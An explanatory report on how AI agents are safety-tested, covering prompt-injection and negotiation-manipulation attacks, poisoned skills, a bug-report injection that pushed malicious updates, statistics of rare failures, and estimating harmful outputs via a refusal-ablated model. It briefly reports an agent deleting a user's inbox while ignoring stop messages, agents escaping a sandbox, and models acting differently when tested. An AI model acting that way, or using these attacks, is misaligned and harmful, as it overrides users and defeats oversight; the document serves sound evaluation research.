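
Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The team also let untrusted people message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice, and gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines. The results therefore show what can happen to a carelessly configured agent, and a cautious owner could have prevented some of it.

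### Strange arguments in simulated markets

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which agents for customers and businesses find each other, negotiate and pay. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues note that smaller models in that market often obeyed planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. They then looked for subtler ways to mislead an agent, using a simpler market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans.

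The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 a bean leaves both better off. They have five turns to agree. A seller that accepts less than $4 a bean makes a loss. In 1,000 rounds between two agents running on GPT-5.1 and using no special tactics, neither side made a loss.

After the models resisted familiar tactics, such as an extreme opening offer, Huang and colleagues gave the buyer stranger ones. They had a model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to bargaining, and turn each into about a dozen tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. An article about neural networks, for example, led to a buyer who claims that a mathematical limit in its payment algorithm stops it from paying more than $3 a bean. Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money in 0.2 per cent of rounds and those on GPT-5.1 in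 0.5 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for the small model Qwen3-4B.

The 1,000 ordinary rounds were a clean test, but they covered only buyers who tried nothing odd. Huang and colleagues warn that losing money on one transaction in 200 would be a serious risk for an agent in charge of a bank account. That rate applies only when the other side uses odd tactics, which most customers don't. It may also understate what a determined cheat could do, because it is an average over thousands of tactics. A few may work far more often than the rest, and a cheat who found one would keep using it.

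The market also makes losses unusually easy to detect, because the researchers set the exact value of every bean. A tester who copied a real shop would have to decide what each item, such as a used bicycle, was worth before they could detect a loss.

### What the tests leave out

Robotics engineers have long known that a controller can work in simulation and fail on a real machine. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents have the same problem and divides it into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world changes in response, and what counts as success. The invoice test shows how much what counts as success matters.

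Sandbox tests often leave out how people would respond to an agent's actions. In *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the test software intercepts and records every action that would affect the outside world. Such a record would show that an agent had sent 59 polite and accurate emails, but not that Rob Pike was furious to receive one. A tester can simulate an angry recipient, but only if they already know that the emails might anger someone.

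Testers also lack a thief's motives. AgentDojo's standard attack is a single generic message, which *AgentDyn* also uses by default. The government testers who used AgentDojo had far more success with attacks they developed against one particular model. A thief has at least as much reason to develop such attacks, and can keep trying for as long as it is profitable.

Most test runs are short and start with no history. Wei and colleagues use conversations of 64 turns, which is long for a test, but they begin each one on a fresh machine. Debenedetti and colleagues filled their test inboxes with invented messages, some written with the help of language models. An assistant that has worked for a year has old commitments in its email and perhaps a false statement in its notes. *AgentCanary* partly addresses this by starting some tests with a memory already corrupted by an attacker. It found that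 attacks working through stored information or long chains of steps did the most damage. These are the attacks that a short run on a fresh machine is least likely to reveal.

Few tests include many agents. In a Microsoft experiment that Huang and colleagues mention, one malicious message spread through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes. Testing one of those agents alone could have shown that it forwards messages, but not how far a message would travel.

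*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) says that simulations cannot fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools, or the conflict between finishing a job and obeying a safety rule. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The sandbox's isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

These gaps can make an agent look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A real bank might phone the firm about a supplier's new account, and a real clerk might notice that the details had changed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes reducing the uncertainty by making the tests more realistic in stages. The tester first adds faulty tools to the simulation, then moves some scenarios to practice versions of real applications, and finally watches the agent do a limited amount of real work, with a person approving any action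 that could have serious consequences.

### The tested model and the assembled agent

Even a perfect sandbox would test only the agent inside it. A developer may test a model with the developer's own scaffolding and a dozen tools, and a user may then connect the same model to OpenClaw, a personal email account and several add-ons written by strangers. Goldman (2026) explains that these add-ons, called skills, let the agent perform tasks such as reading files or running commands, and that OpenClaw decides on its own when to use them and how to combine them (*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*).

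The framework, which is the software a user installs around the model, seems to affect safety. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks and planted hostile text in skills, emails and web pages. Attacks succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time on OpenClaw, 45.8 per cent on NemoClaw and 48.6 per cent on Nanobot. This is only modest evidence, because the test had 120 cases and differences of that size could be due to chance. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) gives further support, reporting that another model, Kimi K2.5, showed clearly different risks on OpenClaw and on KimiClaw, a hosted service built from the same software.

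Add-ons called skills are a more obvious danger. Across all the models and frameworks that Wei and colleagues tested, attacks through skills succeeded 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for emails and 38.4 per cent for web pages. Agents tend to treat skills as trusted instructions, and skills are also the part that a user is most likely to add after the developer has finished testing.

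Developers cannot test every combination of model, framework and skills. Ten models, three frameworks and any five of 100 skills give more than two billion combinations. Even a test of one popular combination soon goes out of date. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids testing inside commercial frameworks because they change between releases, which makes scores impossible to reproduce. It runs every model in the same simple scaffold instead. This makes the comparison between models fair but shows less about the agents people use.

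Users often remove protections that a tester would take for granted. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a technology editor who believes many people install OpenClaw on their own laptops without isolating it, and reports that a security researcher's quick search found hundreds of installations whose control pages anyone on the internet could open. Even Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of her OpenClaw agent. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to stop it.

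Some people had an agent installed on their computers without their consent. Krebs on Security describes an attack that began in January 2026, when someone planted an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI system that sorted the reports read the title, and after several more steps the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. The update installed the agent OpenClaw on thousands of computers, with full access to each one.

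## How does randomness limit what a passed test proves?

Even in a sandbox that matched the real world exactly, an agent could pass a test by luck. Suppose the developer of the email-and-payment assistant runs it 3,000 times on realistic tasks and finds no harmful run. The failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At a million runs a month, that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful runs.

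Passing a longer test lowers the highest failure rate that is still plausible, but only for the conditions tested. Chance also affects the total number of failures in a month much less than it affects the result of a single run. Once a developer has measured a failure rate well, new attackers, users or tools may cause larger errors in the forecast than chance does.

### Where the variation comes from

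Some variation in a model's answers comes from the random sampling of tokens, but some remains even at temperature zero. Engineers at Thinking Machines gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

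The cause was rounding errors that vary with the size of a batch of requests. The batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and with limited precision a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, if the computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, the 0.1 is lost, but it remains if the subtraction comes first. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate speed test, the repeatable versions took 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) also measured how outputs diverge across different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision.

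An agent's surroundings also change between runs. A hotel sells its last room, a search engine reorders its results, or a website takes too long to answer. Even changes that don't matter to the task can affect the outcome. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, gave agents the same desktop tasks three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded all three times on 61 per cent of tasks when the desktop stayed the same, and on 56 per cent when two of the runs had cosmetic differences. Vague instructions also made success less consistent. Spelling out what counted as success raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed all three times from 45 to 58 per cent.

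Small differences can grow over a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a coding agent, at temperature zero, had to change some web software. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Both sentences are sensible, so a reader could not have told from them which run would fail.

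Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in office software, reports the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications, where each extra decision is another chance for runs to diverge. That is a reason to expect more variation on longer jobs.

A developer who made the assistant perfectly repeatable could replay a failure and look for its cause, but the failure rate might not fall. An assistant that always mishandles the same 1 in 1,000 inboxes harms as many users as one that mishandles 1 in 1,000 runs at random. When Gonzalez-Pumariega's team removed the randomness of sampling and batching from three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less reliable. All three still failed to repeat some of their successes.

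### How much repeated runs differ

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the simulated customer-service tasks in a single attempt. On the retail tasks, their chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts was below 25 per cent.

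Later agents can do much more, but they still often fail at tasks they have completed before. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated 32 coding scenarios five times with a mid-range model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) repeated professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The table compares the share of tasks an agent completed at least once with the share it completed every time. The tasks differ between studies, so the table does not rank the agents.

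| Study | Agent's model | Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10 | 78% | 36% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 53% | 16% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 5 | 76% | 49% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 97% | 47% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 28% | 14% |

More recent models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1, have the same problem. Sediqin's team also examined five runs of each task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through typed commands. Each model passed in some runs and failed in others on between 27 and 42 per cent of tasks.

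*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose a good deal, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

Measurements of consistency also depend partly on chance. In one series of repeats, Sediqin's team found that 25 per cent of 87 tasks changed result with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they repeated 50 of those tasks with the same settings, 46 per cent (23 tasks) changed result. Based on the earlier series, they would have expected about 13.

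These studies measured whether agents finished useful work, and failing at a task may do no harm. But harmful actions come from the same random process, so a tester who runs each dangerous scenario once will miss some failures. If an assistant sends a stranger the user's login code in one run out of five, a single run misses the problem 80 per cent of the time, and five independent runs all miss it 33 per cent of the time.

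### The rule of three

Five runs are far too few to reliably find a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. To work out how many runs a tester needs, suppose that every run has the same chance p of doing harm and that the runs are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The chance that a single run does no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n runs does harm is (1 − p)^n.

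Testers usually look for the highest failure rate that would still give the agent a 5 per cent chance of passing. They solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The next table applies the rule to the assistant, at a million runs a month. The last column gives the chance that a test of each length would reveal at least one failure if the true rate were one in 100,000. All the figures assume that runs are independent and that test conditions match real use.

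| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful runs a month at that rate | Chance of detecting a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | over 99.9% |

The upper bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would fail a 3,000-run test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower or even zero. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs would nearly always pass the same test, but would harm about ten users a month after release.

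An agent can also pass by chance if its developer tests it repeatedly. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 runs on average has only a 5 per cent chance of completing a 3,000-run test without a failure. If its developer makes small changes that don't affect the failure rate and repeats the test after each one, the agent has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests. A report of only the passed test would mislead readers who didn't know about the failed ones.

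A developer who wants a prediction rather than a bound can use a formula derived in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). It assumes an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable the program is. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the next s hours will also be free of failures is t / (t + s), so the program has an even chance of running for another t hours before it fails.

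The same formula works almost exactly for independent runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the next 3,000 have an even chance of being clean, but a month of a million runs has only a 0.3 per cent chance. Most developers do start with an opinion, perhaps because they know how an earlier model behaved, and that can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim an even chance of a million clean hours after testing for only a thousand, a developer must have been almost that confident before the test began.

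### When test runs are not independent

Runs in a test are often less independent than the rule of three requires. Suppose the developer's 3,000 runs consist of 30 invented inboxes that the assistant handles 100 times each. If failures were pure chance, this would be as good as testing 3,000 different inboxes. But if the contents of the inbox completely determine whether the assistant fails, the repeats add nothing, and the test has only 30 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The actual bound probably lies between these two figures, and the developer can lower it by testing more inboxes with fewer repeats of each.

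Failures after release can be connected too, because every customer's assistant uses a copy of the same model. Suppose strangers hijack an average of 100 assistants a month. If the hijackings are independent of each other, most months will have between 80 and 120. But one criminal could send the same email to a huge number of inboxes and hijack 1,200 assistants in a day. If that happened once a year and there were no other hijackings, the average would still be 100 a month, but 11 months out of 12 would have none, and a three-month pilot would probably include none.

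### Risk over many steps and many attempts

The formula for a clean test also shows how small risks build up over a long run. If each step has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n steps goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step, a run of 50 steps has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. For the assistant, that would be about 49,000 runs with a failure each month.

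This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an agent's steps usually aren't, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. For the same average risk per step, failures are then concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest are clean, so only 0.1 per cent of runs contain a failure. The share of runs with a failure is highest, at 5 per cent, when no run contains more than one, so the 4.9 per cent calculated for independent steps is close to the worst case.

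Attackers benefit from the same arithmetic. If each try independently has a 2 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the 2 per cent could instead be an average over many wordings of the attack, of which one in 50 always works and the others never do. An attacker who sent 100 different wordings would still have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding, but one who sent a single wording 100 times would have only a 2 per cent chance.

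Repeated attacks seem to fall between two extremes, one where every attempt is independent and one where every attempt has the same result. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its hijacking attempts 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. Repetition is therefore less useful to an attacker than it would be if attempts were independent.

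### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced the limits of passed tests long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

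Nobody can demonstrate extremely high reliability by testing alone. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

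Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures rarely and take a long time to find. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time. Developers who retrain a model to remove an unwanted behavior have the same difficulty, since their earlier failure-free runs came from a different version.

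Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions, and use the output most of them agree on. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That result depends almost entirely on independence, which an experiment by Knight and Leveson suggests is a bad assumption. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

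The same reasoning applies to a developer who has a second model check every email the assistant sends. A cleverly disguised fraudulent email may get past both models, especially if they come from the same company. In the public hijacking competition of 2025, models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. So if each model misses one fraudulent email in 1,000, the developer can't multiply the two rates and conclude that only one in a million will get through.

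An email assistant doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight-control system, and simulated runs are much faster than test flights. Testers can reasonably hope to check for a failure rate below one in 1,000. Even 300,000 runs would cost only $30,000 at ten cents each, though someone would still have to write enough different scenarios.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later agreed, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they argued that as tests get longer, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are correct. For the assistant, a grader that overlooks half of all harmful runs doubles the upper bound from 3/n to 6/n. If the grader doesn't recognise spam at all,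 even a billion clean runs are no evidence that the assistant won't send it.

### Is chance the main problem?

Chance makes it impossible to predict which run will go wrong, but the total number of failures over many runs is fairly steady. When many independent runs each have a small chance of failure, the number of failures usually varies by about the square root of its average. A developer who expects 100 harmful runs a month should therefore see the number typically vary by about 10, or 10 per cent. If the developer expects 10,000, the typical variation is about 100, or 1 per cent.

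When agents are tested repeatedly, individual results can change while the average stays nearly the same. In the *AgentLens* test, 16 of the 32 scenarios switched between pass and fail, but the overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 0.94. Sediqin's team found that agents tended to do worse when repeating tasks with a recorded pass and better when repeating tasks with a recorded failure, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

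The totals vary somewhat. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repairs and found that the overall score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between complete runs of the benchmark. They calculate that, with typical variation, researchers would need 36 complete runs per agent to detect a one-point difference reliably. But a developer planning for 10,000 complaints a month can tolerate an error of a few per cent.

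More testing can reduce errors due to chance, but not errors due to a change in conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another environment. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting an agent over time because companies move databases, change data formats and update tools after it has passed its tests. They also found that many models are sensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The failure rate may therefore change if new customers word their requests differently from the testers.

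These changes can have far larger effects than chance. If the developer expects 100 hijackings a month, bad luck might produce 120. If hostile emails become a hundred times as common, the developer should expect 10,000. Attackers can also find better methods against an unchanged model, as the US institute's testers did. A developer who has already measured a common failure would probably learn more from testing new attacks and new kinds of user than from repeating the old test.

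Chance matters more when a harm is very rare. If an assistant empties a customer's bank account once a year on average, and the cases are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance of no cases in a given year and a 26 per cent chance of at least two. A year without a case is weak evidence that the assistant is safe, and a year with two is weak evidence that it has become worse.

When a failure is common, a developer who knows how much its count varies by chance can notice when conditions have changed. If harmful runs average 100 a month, chance can easily explain a month with 110. A month with 130 would happen by chance less than once in 25 years, so the developer should look for a new attack, a changed tool or a different group of users.

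## Can rare failures be estimated from a small test?

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a developer can conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The rule uses only whether each run passed or failed, not how close it came to failing. A run may pass because the request had no chance of getting a harmful answer, or because it had a 2 per cent chance and the model happened to refuse. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

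The estimates are often within a factor of ten for single answers to written requests, provided later requests resemble the tested ones. No study seems to have tried these methods on full runs of an agent with tools.

### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given input produces a defined behaviour when the model answers it once. If a model would answer a request harmfully in three of every 1,000 attempts, the request's elicitation probability is 0.3 per cent.

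A tester can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a request by sending the request many times and counting the harmful answers. If the harm consists of one fixed sentence, the tester can more quickly multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in that sentence. This takes one pass through the model and works even for a sentence that would appear once in a billion answers.

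If the inputs after release have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Many tiny risks can add up across requests, as they can across the steps of a long run. But a few requests often account for most of the risk, so the forecaster mainly needs to estimate the highest elicitation probabilities among untested requests.

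### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The more requests a model receives, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. A test of 1,000 requests gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) is higher than any elicitation probability the tester has seen.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

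ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50 per cent has 0.37.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of values above ψ, a Gumbel distribution with centre μ and spread β has

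S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

For high scores, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

This is a straight line, which can be written as aψ + b. The highest scores of many other distributions follow a line of the same form. Since one request in n scores above the threshold for n requests, S equals 1/n there, and the threshold is

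ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so each tenfold increase in n raises the threshold by the same amount. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test to find a and b, extends the line, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the tenth-highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth-highest is roughly what the highest would be in a test of 100 requests, so a tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line is drawn through these two points alone, to keep the arithmetic simple, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

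| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The model would almost certainly have refused all 1,000 requests in the test, but the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

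Jones and colleagues tried this on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests meant to draw out the answer. It wrote each request without seeing how the tested model had responded to the others, so the simulated attackers did not adapt.

The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the true highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also compared their method with a simpler one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

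When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes. The next table converts the average errors from powers of ten into factors.

| What the researchers forecast | Error with the line | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 240-fold |
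| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of requests above a set danger level | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |

The average error was 50-fold, yet 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes far off, and it does not yet come with a margin of error that would help a developer tell which forecasts are unreliable. Testing 1,000 requests instead of 100 cut the average error for the highest elicitation probability almost fivefold.

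The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst request in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the danger.

A model can give the same dangerous fact in many wordings, so a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counting those that contained a keyword indicating the dangerous information. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test request had reached 50 per cent but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this three times out of four. This is the more relevant result for a developer,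 although the largest simulated deployment had only 10,000 requests.

They also looked at harm that no user asks for. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as resisting being switched off. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by about 15 per cent on average. But a multiple-choice answer may not match what the model would do in an open-ended conversation, and is even less likely to match what it would do with access to an email account.

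### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Repeated sampling finds harmful answers in models that look safe when asked once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five downloadable models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. One request was for an email to trick people into revealing their banking details. They first took a single answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge whether any was harmful.

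| Model | Harmful in the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can change with the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples.

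Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would record at least one "harmful" answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model always refused. Olmo's figure is only 18 per cent, which suggests that the judge makes such mistakes much less often. Most of Llama's 74 per cent is therefore probably real, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals more often than Olmo's.

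These failures are not even very rare by the standards of a large product, but measuring them this way takes more than three million answers per model, ten thousand for each of 313 requests.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

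To make the less safe version, researchers compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. To keep the answers closer to what the original would have written, they can also blend the two models, or have the altered model write only the first few tokens before the original takes over.

Each harmful answer then gets a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled:

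estimate = (1/k) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the harmful answers x

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the less safe version's probability of giving it. Suppose a request has only two possible harmful answers, A and B.

| Answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
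| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Anything harmless | 99.99% | 80% | not counted |

The original model has a one-in-10,000 chance of answering harmfully, so 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful answers. But 500 samples from the less safe version should contain about 50 of each kind of harmful answer. Their weights add up to 50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate.

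In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. It also worked for milder faults, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, in reply to innocent questions. But the researchers could check their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples, so they had no good reference for failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

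The technique can fail badly if the less safe version misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose there is also a harmful answer C, which the original gives 0.01 per cent of the time and the less safe version only 0.001 per cent. The true risk is now 0.02 per cent. Most sets of 500 samples will contain no C, so the estimate will be half the true value, and the samples will give no sign of the error. If C appears once, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 2 per cent, 100 times the true value.

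### A small change of wording

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the tested models, and found that a paraphrase could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

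That second wording was the worst of 25, and one in a million is far below what the researchers could verify. But a simpler check, in which they sampled 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests, supports the finding. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests, and to 61 per cent with the most harmful paraphrase of each.

A developer who has carefully measured the risk of one request for a phishing email therefore knows little about the risk when another customer words it differently. The straight-line forecast requires estimates for many wordings, and importance sampling produces those estimates with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30 per cent of their paraphrases to predict the worst of the other 70 per cent, with good results. Their split was random, though, so most of the requests in the second group probably closely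 resembled some in the first. Real users will make requests that don't closely resemble any in the test.

### When later requests differ from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With only 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all 11 models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

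Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and bigger tests did not show the same bias. For one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer can't correct the forecast by always multiplying it by ten, because the error changes direction as the test gets bigger.

Schwarzer and Niekum give several causes for the errors. Forecasts are too low when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test happened to miss, because the line is fitted only to ordinary inputs. They are too high when the scores level off near a maximum, because the line keeps rising. Chance also contributes, since a line fitted to ten scores would tend to overshoot even if the scores followed a perfect straight line. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34 per cent of cases.

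For an email assistant, the biggest worry is probably that the test leaves out a kind of input. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret. They made forecasts from the mildest family of attacks, then exposed the model to other families, some of which used text that a program had optimised to break it. The forecast underestimated the worst leak in 67 of 70 cases. Criminals who change their methods create the same problem. For instance, a line fitted to the old hijacking attacks in AgentDojo would have given no information about the much stronger ones that government testers then developed.

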